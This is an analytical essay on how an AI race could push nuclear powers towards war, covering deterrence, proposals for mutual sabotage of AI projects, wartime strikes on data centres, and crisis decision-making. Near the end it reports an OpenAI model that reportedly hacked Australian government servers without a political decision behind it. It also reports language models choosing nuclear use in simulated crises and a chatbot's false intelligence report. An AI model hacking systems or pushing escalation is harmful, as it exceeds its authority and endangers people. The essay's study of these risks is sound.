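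The evidence from 2026 suggests that the large arsenals are still secure. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* concludes that an attack that would destroy a large fraction of American nuclear forces is extremely difficult to imagine. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) reports that experts don't see an imminent collapse in Russia's ability to retaliate. China's smaller arsenal has less margin. The longer-term direction is harder to judge. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that new technologies may give states reasons to strike first, but may also help their rivals restore the balance.

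### What a frightened government might do

Fearon's conclusion is mainly about the attacker, who must be almost certain of success. A defender needs much less evidence to become worried. In the example of the 40 launchers, a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all is far too low for an attacker, but it means the defender has about a one-in-eight chance of losing every launcher if it is attacked. The defender also can't tell whether its rival's chance of destroying each launcher is 0.95 or 0.99, because the rival keeps its tracking methods secret.

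AI makes this uncertainty worse. Rendall and colleagues point out that states can't count AI as easily as they count planes and missiles. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that if AI could reliably find submarines, a state could become less confident that it can retaliate. According to Press, even people who doubt that AI will find hidden weapons accept that commanders will feel less sure of their own.

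Missile defence has already had this effect. Russia appears to have pursued Poseidon partly because it worried about American defences and the American withdrawal from the treaty that limited them, although the existing interceptors couldn't stop a large Russian attack. Russia is also developing Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that may be able to stay in the air for a very long time. Launching it early in a crisis could protect it from a first strike and warn an enemy to back down, but the enemy might think an attack had begun.

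A government that feared a rival's AI could build more warheads, so that more would survive an attack. But the rival might see the larger arsenal as a threat and build more weapons too. The government could also disperse its missile trucks and keep them moving, which would make them harder to destroy but more prone to accidents. The rival might also mistake the movement for preparation to attack.

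A government that feared for its command system might let local commanders launch without orders from the capital. An enemy then couldn't prevent retaliation by cutting communications, but more people could start a nuclear war by mistake. A government might instead automate part of the decision, as in the Soviet Dead Hand system. Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

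Launch on warning means firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands. It protects missiles in silos, but a false alarm could start a war. To use invented figures, suppose a country has one serious false alarm every ten years, and this policy adds a 1 per cent chance that such an alarm ends in a launch. The policy then adds a 0.1 per cent risk of a mistaken launch each year. It reduces the total risk of nuclear war only if it lowers the yearly chance of an enemy's first strike by more than 0.1 percentage points. A government that greatly overestimated the chance of a first strike could easily adopt a policy that made war more likely.

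*Against racing to AGI* argues that as disarming strikes become more feasible, nuclear powers will move towards hair-trigger alert and take ambiguous signs of attack more seriously. But states don't always react to vulnerability this way. For years China kept an arsenal that a rival might have destroyed, and said it didn't need assured retaliation, though it has since been building a more secure force. Press thinks a country can still protect its deterrent without launch on warning or a major expansion of its arsenal, by combining hardened weapons with mobile ones.

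Fearon partly accepts the danger. He writes that efforts to restore a second strike "may come along with dangers and heightened risks", and he thinks mutual fear in a crisis is more likely to cause nuclear war than a planned first strike. This considerably qualifies his reassurance, because his argument that deterrence will survive relies on states taking countermeasures. Decoys and better-protected communications add little danger but may take years to put in place, and new submarines take longer. A government can adopt a launch-on-warning policy much sooner, so if it believes a rival is months from a breakthrough, it may choose this more dangerous option because no other would be ready in time.

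## Sabotage and strikes against AI programmes, and how they could escalate

A government that fears a rival's AI programme could attack it, perhaps starting with a deniable cyberattack. Some researchers think the threat of sabotage could discourage every great power from trying to dominate the rest, while their critics think it would make war more likely. In 2026 states at war bombed commercial data centres for the first time, though apparently not to stop a rival from winning the AI race.

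### The proposal for mutual sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter rivals from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage their AI projects. They fear that a state with sole control of superintelligence could invent weapons faster than others could respond, and might even undo nuclear deterrence. Its rivals couldn't rely on its promises to use this power peacefully, and they would also be in danger if it lost control of the AI. They would therefore have a strong reason to stop the project.

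States also have the means to attack rivals' AI programmes, at least for now. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile.

They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and design their own successors. They consider this the most plausible way for a small lead to become decisive. It's also a plausible way for developers to lose control, because people would oversee very little of the work.

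States could respond to a rival's AI programme with espionage, which they already practise. They could then escalate to covert sabotage of model training, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating slowly gives the other side several chances to back down.

As well as making threats, rivals would have to keep this arrangement stable by discussing which activities would provoke them and by not fortifying their data centres in ways that others might see as a drastic escalation. Inspections would eventually supplement spying. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the arrangement would hold off a bid for dominance for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify.

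MAIM is partly a prediction that states will sabotage threatening AI projects regardless of advice, and partly advice on making that sabotage less dangerous. Delaney's review of artificial superintelligence (ASI) deterrence for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, treats the two separately. A reader could accept the prediction and still think that following the advice would make matters worse.

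### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers don't attack because each could destroy the other in return. Under MAIM, however, states threaten to act before a rival finishes its AI rather than after it attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja call such action preemption, though most of it would be preventive. They argue that a bid for total dominance could itself count as an act of war.

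In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney object that AI deterrence isn't like nuclear deterrence. As Hendrycks and Khoja summarise their case, retaliation would be less reliable and the victim might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't need retaliation or a known culprit, because a government may hesitate to start an expensive project if it expects someone to ruin it, even if it will never learn who did.

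That answers the objection about blame, but MAIM still differs from nuclear deterrence in a more basic way. Nuclear deterrence has succeeded when nobody uses the weapons, whereas a government that relies on MAIM may have to carry out its threat repeatedly. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War. Peace during the Cold War depended on neither side being able to gain from a first strike, but MAIM makes striking first the normal response to danger.

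Hendrycks and Khoja say the nuclear comparison was only meant to help explain the idea, and that nuclear deterrence itself worked under imperfect conditions. This is fair, since MAIM could differ from nuclear deterrence and still succeed. But if the comparison is only an illustration, eighty years without a nuclear war are not evidence that MAIM would work.

### Knowing when to act

*Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Its author, David Abecassis, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. Three conditions concern the red line, the point at which a rival's conduct triggers an attack. The rival must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the line, the other side must be able to see the crossing, and both must know where the line is. The other four are that the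 deterring side has the means to carry out its threat, that it has the will to do so, that the penalty exceeds the rival's likely gain, and that the rival responds to incentives.

Abecassis thinks the red line is the weakest part of MAIM. AI already helps people do AI research, and its share of the work can grow gradually, so there may be no moment that clearly justifies an attack. A model trained for ordinary programming may also be good at AI research, and developers can improve it after training in ways they can't fully predict. If the red line is fully automated research, a rival may have very little time to respond once someone crosses it.

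Hendrycks and Khoja respond that most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months or years, which would be long enough to intervene. They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be exact. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft and drones near NATO countries. Russia doesn't know exactly what would get them shot down, but it would probably take more risks if it knew that nobody would fire.

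In both examples, everyone can tell that a power grid has failed or an aircraft has crossed a border. But from outside a company's data centre, research by ten thousand AI systems may look much like research by a thousand people with AI assistants. A foreign government would be unsure how much automation was taking place, as well as how much was too much.

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published by AI Frontiers, is about this lack of visibility. RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr warned that each side would study the other's AI with "an intensity verging on paranoia". They feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which a misunderstanding could start a war.

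Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous but say it would be dangerous in a race to superintelligence with or without MAIM. They think the threat of sabotage would give rivals a reason to accept inspections, which would reduce the danger. Abecassis finds this circular because a state needs inspections to know which projects to threaten, but is supposed to get them by threatening those projects. The state could threaten something else, such as a rival's ordinary industry, but that would be blackmail, which states have good reason to resist.

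The race would be dangerous without MAIM, but MAIM could add to the danger if it made officials more willing to act on thin evidence. It could also reduce the danger by getting rivals to talk about what alarms them. No government has adopted it as a policy, so there is little evidence of either effect.

Abecassis would prefer a much earlier red line, such as manufacturing advanced chips or gathering large amounts of computing power in one place. Foreign governments can monitor chip factories and large data centres more easily than they can monitor research. A red line this early would prevent or delay many of AI's benefits.

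### Whether sabotage would stop a programme

Abecassis expects that spoiling a training run, damaging hardware or destroying buildings would delay an AI programme rather than defeat it. Developers watch training closely and can go back to an earlier copy of the model if something goes wrong. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the machines it could have. AI hardware varies in type and belongs to many operators, so disabling all of it at once would be even harder. In tabletop exercises Abecassis has observed, the American and Chinese teams repeatedly sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides slowed down, but no attack in his admittedly small sample stopped AI development.

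Delaney gives some reasons to think sabotage could be more effective. Computing power is still concentrated in relatively few places, and spreading it out or protecting it would take time and money that a developer would rather spend on research. A developer that suspected tampering might also stop trusting its own models with military work, which would make a decisive advantage harder to gain.

Sabotage that only delays a rival may not deter it, however. As Rehman and his colleagues noted, a state that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is wrecked, so it may as well try. Suppose a successful bid for superintelligence is worth 10 to a government and an attempt costs 1. If the only penalty for failure is the wasted cost, the government does better to try unless sabotage works more than 90 per cent of the time. If the rival also inflicts a punishment of 5 whenever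 it stops the project, that threshold falls to 60 per cent.

These figures are invented, but they illustrate the dilemma Abecassis describes. When sabotage is unreliable, a threat strong enough to deter probably has to include attacks on targets other than AI, and those attacks are the most likely to escalate. He adds that cautious leaders might give up sooner than this arithmetic implies, because a high chance of losing a huge investment or starting a larger conflict could deter them even when the average outcome looks good.

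Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM could help even if a rival carries on. Governments could reserve their most serious threats for the most dangerous research methods, to push the rival towards safer ones, and the rival would have to divert resources to defence. The more modest aim here is to make the race slower and less reckless rather than to stop it.

### Attacks on data centres in 2026

The war between Iran and the United States and Israel has given the first evidence of how physical attacks affect data centres. Before dawn on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and an attack also hit one in Bahrain. According to Georgia Tech, no country had deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime before. There had been cyberattacks, however. Asia Times' *What Iran's Amazon data center attacks reveal about modern war* (2026) describes one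 in 2024 in which Ukrainian hackers destroyed data at a Russian centre with military links.

The March strikes interrupted banking, payments and delivery apps across the region. In *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, Kahn (2026) reports that an Iranian news agency justified the Bahrain strike by saying that such centres support the enemy's military and intelligence work. The American armed forces use Amazon's cloud. News organisations have reported that the armed forces also used Claude, an Anthropic AI model that runs on that cloud, to help identify targets in Iran. It's not clear whether the strikes affected any military computing.

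Both sides attacked data centres. SMEX, a digital rights group in Beirut, reported that American and Israeli forces hit at least two in Tehran, one of them linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Guard published a list of 29 technology sites in the region that it intended to strike. In April Iran threatened Stargate UAE, a planned AI data centre in Abu Dhabi backed by OpenAI and other American companies.

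Fighting resumed in July after a pause, and Iran said it had fired cruise missiles at the Amazon site in Bahrain. Iran called this retaliation for an American strike on an unfinished nuclear power plant, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Nobody confirmed the attack at first, but The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted* (2026) says satellite images support the claim. By August, Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centres between them, according to Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). Attacks have since spread beyond the Gulf, and Hall's *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (2026) also mentions Russia and Ukraine.

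Amazon's data centres in the Gulf have been slow to recover from the strikes. In September, about six months after the first strikes, Amazon said it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was still effectively offline (Haranas (2026), *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Customers who kept copies elsewhere could usually carry on. An AI developer that had done the same would keep its trained models, though it might lose the computing power it needed to train the next one.

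These attacks are weaker evidence of whether a government would bomb data centres to win an AI race, because Iran was already at war and wanted to hurt the Gulf economies and the American military. It also hit an American company's property abroad, not the United States itself. The strikes show that data centres can become ordinary military targets once armies depend on them. In a war over Taiwan, the United States and China would have the same reason to attack each other's data centres, even if neither cared who reached AGI first.

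### Whether the threat is believable against a nuclear power

Iran could reach its neighbours' data centres with cheap drones, but most American and Chinese data centres are deep inside their own countries. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* suggests that this protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks. Mazarr and his colleagues doubt that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They add that a state that reached superintelligence before the attack might be able to prevent it.

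A few very large sites may do most of an AI programme's important work, so a handful of strikes could do serious damage. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) reports experts' concern that American security agencies have little spare computing capacity to replace what they might lose in a war. But each strike would be an attack on a nuclear power's home territory, and no leader could be sure how that power would respond.

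Supporters of MAIM rely on gradual escalation to make the threat believable. China might not convince Washington that it would fire missiles over an AI project, but it could start with a cyberattack, something states already do routinely, and escalate step by step to show its resolve. Delaney thinks each more violent step is much less likely than the one before it.

He breaks the prediction into three claims and, for simplicity, treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it will take action that delays American AI by at least six months. If China causes such a delay, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The probability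 of all three is therefore about 25 per cent.

Delaney's figures also imply a 17 per cent chance that China sabotages American AI and the United States does not back down. War would not necessarily follow, because Washington might simply rebuild in better-protected sites. But if one in ten such confrontations became a general war, they would add 1.7 percentage points to the risk of war over the whole period. Delaney's numbers are one researcher's judgements, and the one in ten is invented, but on these figures sabotage could add noticeably to the risk of war even if most confrontations ended without one.

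Abecassis asked in 2025 why states weren't already threatening or sabotaging each other's AI, apart from restricting chip exports. Mazarr's explanation is that neither Washington nor Beijing yet expects a sudden strategic defeat. He thinks superintelligence will arrive through many small and uneven steps, which would give neither side an obvious moment to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could make progress much more abrupt.

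### Why both sides might sabotage anyway

Two governments can have an incentive to sabotage each other's AI programmes even if neither wants a war. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the US-China race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. In this model, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but when the two states choose only once, both choose sabotage.

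The following payoffs are invented but have the same structure as Root's. The first number in each pair is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese one.

| | China holds back | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| US sabotages | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by sabotaging and 3 by holding back. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 by sabotaging and 0 by holding back. Sabotage is better for the United States in both cases, and the same is true for China, so both sabotage and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

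Root then adds "wonder weapons", meaning destabilising weapons that an AGI breakthrough might make possible. He also lets the states play repeatedly and strike preemptively. Each addition makes the competition more unstable.

The result for repetition is surprising, because repeated play often helps people cooperate. In the table's example, if each state would respond to sabotage by sabotaging in every later round, both would hold back as long as they valued the next round more than a third as much as the present one. A wonder weapon could remove this restraint. If a state could sabotage its rival once, build the weapon first and receive a payoff of 4 in every later round, the victim could not punish it, and no amount of patience would make holding back worthwhile. Preemptive strikes also add crisis instability.

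Root finds that cooperation becomes possible when he includes dangers that both states share, such as misuse or loss of control of AI. Suppose these dangers make any outcome 2 points worse for each state unless both hold back. If China holds back, restraint is now worth 3 to the United States and sabotage only 2. But if China sabotages, the United States still does better to sabotage too. Cooperation therefore depends on each government trusting the other to hold back.

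MAIM's supporters hope the threat of sabotage will produce restraint, but in Root's simplest game the states carry out the sabotage and keep racing. Abecassis saw something similar in his exercises. Such sabotage would also weaken the case for racing as a way to get AI sooner, because each side would be slowing the other down. The model leaves out a lot, including that real governments can choose how much to sabotage, may not know who sabotaged them, and may be punished at home or abroad for starting a conflict.

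### How a cyberattack could lead to war

Suppose Chinese intelligence reports that an American company is about to automate its AI research. At least five decisions would separate that report from open war.

1. Beijing decides whether to interfere. It could keep watching, try to steal the results or ask for talks. Instead, it orders a covert cyberattack that ruins months of training.
2. The company isn't sure whether it has found an attack or a fault of its own. It tells Washington, which has to decide whether to blame China on incomplete evidence. Officials could protest in private while the company restores an earlier copy. They choose to attack Chinese AI data centres through their computer networks.
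3. Some of those data centres also serve the Chinese military, and the attack disrupts its communications. Beijing has to judge whether this was an accident or the beginning of something larger. It could ask for an explanation and accept it. But the American company has meanwhile moved its work to a better-protected site, so Beijing orders physical sabotage inside the United States.
4. The sabotage kills several people. Washington could treat it as a crime, impose sanctions, or offer to slow its own AI if China does the same. It decides that this was an armed attack and fires missiles at a Chinese base.
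5. Beijing could absorb the strike and negotiate. If it hits American forces in return, two nuclear powers are at war.

If each decision had an independent 50 per cent chance of leading to the next step, the whole sequence would end in war about 3 per cent of the time. But the decisions wouldn't be independent, because the same beliefs would influence all of them. Suppose that half the time leaders think the stakes are moderate and have a 10 per cent chance of taking each step. The other half of the time they think national survival is at stake, and the chance is 90 per cent. The average for each step is still 50 per cent, but the chance of war rises to about 30 per cent. These figures are again invented, but they suggest that having many chances to stop is much less reassuring when leaders on both sides are convinced that AI will decide everything.

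Better protection for data centres could either stop this sequence or escalate it. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse and harden its AI infrastructure, and Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, also favour resilience, since an attack that will probably fail is less tempting. The Gulf strikes have already pushed the UAE in this direction, and Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that it is considering underground sites. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, think a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. If its cyberattacks stopped working, a government that could accept second place would probably give up, but one that expected to lose its independence might launch missiles.

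## How an AI race could push a crisis towards nuclear war

A war between nuclear powers could also begin without any attack on an AI programme. In a crisis over something else, two governments that want peace may each come to fear that the other is about to strike. An AI race could make this more likely by changing what leaders believe about each other and how long they have to check those beliefs.

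### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling used a burglary to explain what he called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. A man hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think the man is about to shoot, and the man may shoot because he suspects the burglar thinks so.

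A simple threshold shows when such fear becomes a reason to attack. Let F be the cost to a government of striking first, including any retaliation, and S the cost of being struck first. Holding back costs nothing if the other side also holds back. If the government believes the chance of an enemy attack is q, holding back has an expected cost of q × S. Striking looks better once that exceeds F:

q > F/S

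Suppose S is 100. If F is 60, the government has to think an attack is more than 60 per cent likely before striking first looks better. If F falls to 20, the likelihood only has to be above 20 per cent. A secure second strike keeps the threshold high, because an attacker that will suffer terrible retaliation anyway does little to reduce its losses by going first. If going first doesn't reduce them at all, F equals S, and even certainty that an attack is coming gives the government no reason to strike first.

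Each government's estimate of q has to include the chance that the other will strike out of fear. Suppose Washington's threshold is 20 per cent, and it sees a 15 per cent chance that Beijing has already decided to attack. That alone would not lead it to strike. But Washington also thinks that if Beijing hasn't decided to attack, there is a 10 per cent chance it will wrongly conclude that an American attack is coming and strike first. This raises Washington's estimate of q to 23.5 per cent, which is above its threshold. Beijing can reason the same way about Washington. If the threshold were 60 per cent, the same suspicions would leave the estimate well below it.

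Neither side here gains by attacking a rival that holds back, so war would start only if one side feared that the other would attack. This differs from Root's Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each state gains by sabotaging a rival that holds back.

### What the threshold leaves out

Governments in a crisis have more than two choices, since they can also wait an hour, telephone the other side or send their missile trucks out of garrison. Waiting usually keeps open the option of striking later, so a government may sensibly hold back even when its fear is above the threshold. F is also a guess, and it could be much too low if the enemy launches as soon as it sees the attack coming. A leader may also refuse to kill millions of people because of a suspicion.

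Psychological biases can push the other way, and McDermott (2026) discusses four that authoritarian leaders have more freedom to act on. Overconfidence and the planning fallacy (expecting plans to go more smoothly than they do) could make leaders underestimate F. The illusion of validity, or too much faith in one's own judgement, could make them too sure of q. The prominence effect leads people to let the goal that seems most important, such as national security, override everything else.

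*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans in which several psychological effects increased support for nuclear strikes, especially among people with strongly punitive attitudes. One was psychic numbing, the tendency to feel less for each victim as their number grows. Even opponents of nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as projected American troop deaths rose. Survey respondents may decide differently from a president with advisers, but a leader who feels little difference between twenty million deaths and sixty million is unlikely to weigh F and S properly.

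### How a race could change the calculation

The threshold assumes that peace costs nothing, and a race could make that false. A government that thinks it is losing the race may expect to face a much stronger rival in the next crisis. If C is the cost of that expected decline, striking looks better once q exceeds (F − C)/(S − C). With S at 100, the thresholds are:

| Cost of striking first (F) | Threshold if peace costs nothing | Threshold if peace costs 10 |
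|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60% | 56% |
| 40 | 40% | 33% |
| 20 | 20% | 11% |

The expected decline matters most when F is already low. But only a government that expected to lose much of its independence would set C as high as 10, because that is a tenth as bad as suffering a nuclear surprise attack.

Peter W. Singer, who writes about the future of war, thinks policymakers do tend to see AI in these terms. In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), he points out that China deters the United States with about 600 warheads, 16 per cent of the American total of 3,700. He doubts that any leader would tolerate having 16 per cent of a rival's AI capability. When the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 exceeded American expectations, commentators immediately called it a "Sputnik moment". Similar news during a crisis could suddenly make peace look worse. However, Washington has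 loosened its chip export controls, which suggests that its own estimate of C is still low.

A race could also change leaders' beliefs about the advantage of striking first. According to an article published by the World Economic Forum (2018), which quotes the RAND researcher Edward Geist, AI surveillance "might convince an adversary that it is vulnerable to a disarming first strike". If Beijing believes American AI can find China's missile trucks, it expects to lose more if it is struck first, which raises S. It also expects Washington to be readier to strike, which raises q. Both changes push Beijing towards striking early, even if the American system doesn't work.

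Singer compares today's belief that AI favours the attacker with the belief of many leaders before 1914 that railways and fast-firing artillery did. The earlier belief helped drive the rush to war, but the new technology turned out to favour the defence.

Leaders may also have less time to respond to an attack. According to Singer, they have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming nuclear strike and decide how to respond. Boost-glide weapons, such as Russia's Avangard and China's DF-27, use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around sensors, so defenders detect them later and could have only a few minutes. A submarine close to an enemy's coast could already strike within about ten minutes. But shorter warnings could still lead to worse decisions, because hurried leaders tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. In the Cuban missile crisis, many of the most dangerous proposals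 came in the early days, and Kennedy's advisers had time to drop them.

Having time to check an alarm can greatly change leaders' estimate of whether they are under attack. Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm 1 per cent of the time when there is none. On a quiet day, when leaders think the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000, an alarm raises their estimate to about 9 per cent. In a crisis, when they already think the chance is 1 in 20, the same alarm raises it to 84 per cent. If they have time to check a second, independent system of the same quality and it detects nothing, their estimate falls back to 5 per cent.

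Checking one system's output against a second system may take longer than leaders have. The check is also much less useful if both systems rely on the same AI model, because they may make the same mistake.

AI could make warnings more accurate and advice calmer, and Rendall and colleagues accept that it might lead to more rational decisions. But they worry that leaders will rely too heavily on systems that miss things people grasp intuitively and that an enemy might manipulate. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. For example, an AI trained on Chinese submarines' peacetime behavior might flag almost everything they do in a crisis as alarming. Singer also notes that there is no data from a two-sided nuclear war to train AI on.

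Rendall and colleagues point out that a state might enter a crisis without knowing that an enemy has already compromised its computer systems. It might then stand firm while the intruder expects it to give way. If the state discovers the intrusion during the crisis, it may think an attack has begun.

A government may also blame the wrong party for a cyberattack. In September 2026, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. In The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), Cory Alpert writes that the incident raised the prospect of hostile acts by AI systems "without a political decision behind them". A government that found a similar intrusion in its warning network during a crisis would probably suspect its rival first.

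The two sides may also disagree about who is stronger. Suppose each would lose 10 per cent of the prize by fighting a conventional war. If Washington thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, it will want at least 60 per cent of the prize. If Beijing thinks its own chance is 60 per cent, it will want at least 50 per cent, and no deal can satisfy both. Governments have always misjudged their relative strength, but AI is unusually hard to count or test from outside. Singer recalls the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the 1950s, when Americans wrongly believed the Soviet Union had gained big leads in weapons that were much easier to count than AI. He adds that rival military AI systems may first meet in battle, because neither side will reveal beforehand what its own can do.

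### Taiwan

These dangers could easily arise together over Taiwan. China claims the island, and the United States arms Taiwan without saying clearly whether it would fight to defend it. Taiwan also makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to escalate to war.

A crisis could begin by accident. Jaffer and Jones (2024), in *Artificial Instinct*, imagine an American destroyer breaking down in the Taiwan Strait in 2026 and Chinese forces blocking the ships that come to help. If fighting followed, American forces would want to destroy missiles that threatened their ships. But China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so Beijing might think the Americans were attacking its nuclear forces. If it also believed that American AI could find the rest of those forces, it would have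 a reason to use them quickly.

Many people think Taiwan's chip factories make war less likely, an idea often called the "silicon shield". The factories depend on machines, materials and expertise from several countries, so an invader might capture factories that no longer worked. Chinese industry would then suffer along with everyone else's. The United States also has more reason to defend Taiwan because it depends on the island, and Beijing has to take that into account.

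This argument works best if both sides care mainly about how much they would lose. In a race, each may care more about losing less than its rival. American export controls already limit China's access to the most advanced chips, so losing Taiwan's factories might hurt China less than it would hurt the United States. If the American lead is seven months, as Pimpale estimates, a loss that set American developers back two years and Chinese developers only one would put China five months ahead.

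Fear of losing Taiwan's chip factories might also make the United States more willing to fight, or to destroy them so that China couldn't capture them. Building factories elsewhere would reduce US dependence on Taiwan. But if China concluded that the United States no longer needed Taiwan, it might think an attack was safer.

China is unlikely to invade Taiwan over chips alone. Its claim to the island is decades older than the AI race, and a lead of a few months in AI would be little to gain from a war that might turn nuclear. Chinese leaders could decide differently if they believed those months would determine who dominated the world. The silicon shield is therefore weakest in the kind of race Katzke and Futerman describe, in which governments expect superintelligence to be decisive.

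### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In early 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published an experiment in which three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games against each other. On each turn, a model chose from a ladder of actions that ran up to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used a nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games, but most of this use was tactical, meaning limited strikes rather than attempts to destroy the other country.

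Payne also added random accidents, in which the game occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. Only that model was told the action was unintended. This is close to Schelling's problem, because the opponent was shown just the action and had to decide whether it was a mistake or an attack.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises the design because the accidents could only make matters worse. According to the post's full title, strategic nuclear war was twice as likely to come from an accident as from a model's own decision. The accidents happened only after a game had reached the nuclear part of the ladder, so they can't explain how the games got there, but they may have pushed some games further up.

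The 95 per cent figure is also hard to interpret without people playing the same games. A scenario that offers nuclear options on every turn may lead human players to use them too. Jaffer and Jones's destroyer crisis was better designed in this respect, because a committee of people and GPT-4 managed it at the same time. But they used GPT-4 without training it for the task, and it is now a very old model.

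These games are weak evidence that a government would let an AI launch nuclear weapons, but somewhat better evidence of the advice a model might give. A model that readily chose nuclear options in a game could suggest them just as readily to an officer who asked it to list responses to a Chinese blockade, and the list might reach a president without anyone noticing the bias.

### The Chinese ship

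American forces came close to acting on a false AI-assisted report about China in the spring of 2026. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, an article in *The Intercept* (Biddle, 2026), says the incident could have led to human extinction. It relies on a CNN story, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which cites four unnamed people familiar with what happened.

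According to CNN's sources, an intelligence report circulated during the war with Iran said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The American military prepared to intercept it. Two sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Officials then looked more closely at the report, found that an AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and stopped the operation.

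*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives more detail on how the mistake spread. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked the chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence and reached the false conclusion. The analyst also had AI write up this conclusion in the usual format, so it looked like any other military intelligence.

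CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, and the Pentagon didn't respond to its questions. The American military's Middle East headquarters, Central Command, gave no immediate reply either, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", but that is one person's judgement. China might have answered a boarding with a protest, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that either side was considering nuclear weapons.

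Even so, the incident shows how a chatbot's error can pass through a bureaucracy to the armed forces. The military caught it because somebody had time to check the source. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the armed forces had no joint guidelines for catching them.

### Whether AI would start the war, or people would

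In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), the psychologist Paul Slovic and the security researcher Herbert Lin warn that AI at its present level could trigger a nuclear war. They say it could do so by amplifying people's blind spots, speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information in a crisis. Slovic and Lin mostly share Singer's worries, although the title of his article seems to contradict them.

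Singer denies that any government will hand a nuclear launch decision to a machine. American law calls for keeping a human involved in nuclear decisions, and Presidents Xi and Biden agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch. Singer gives more weight to politics, because leaders who trust their own judgement won't give up the most important decision of their lives, and in China one man holds the authority to launch. He also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which involved using AI for nuclear decisions.

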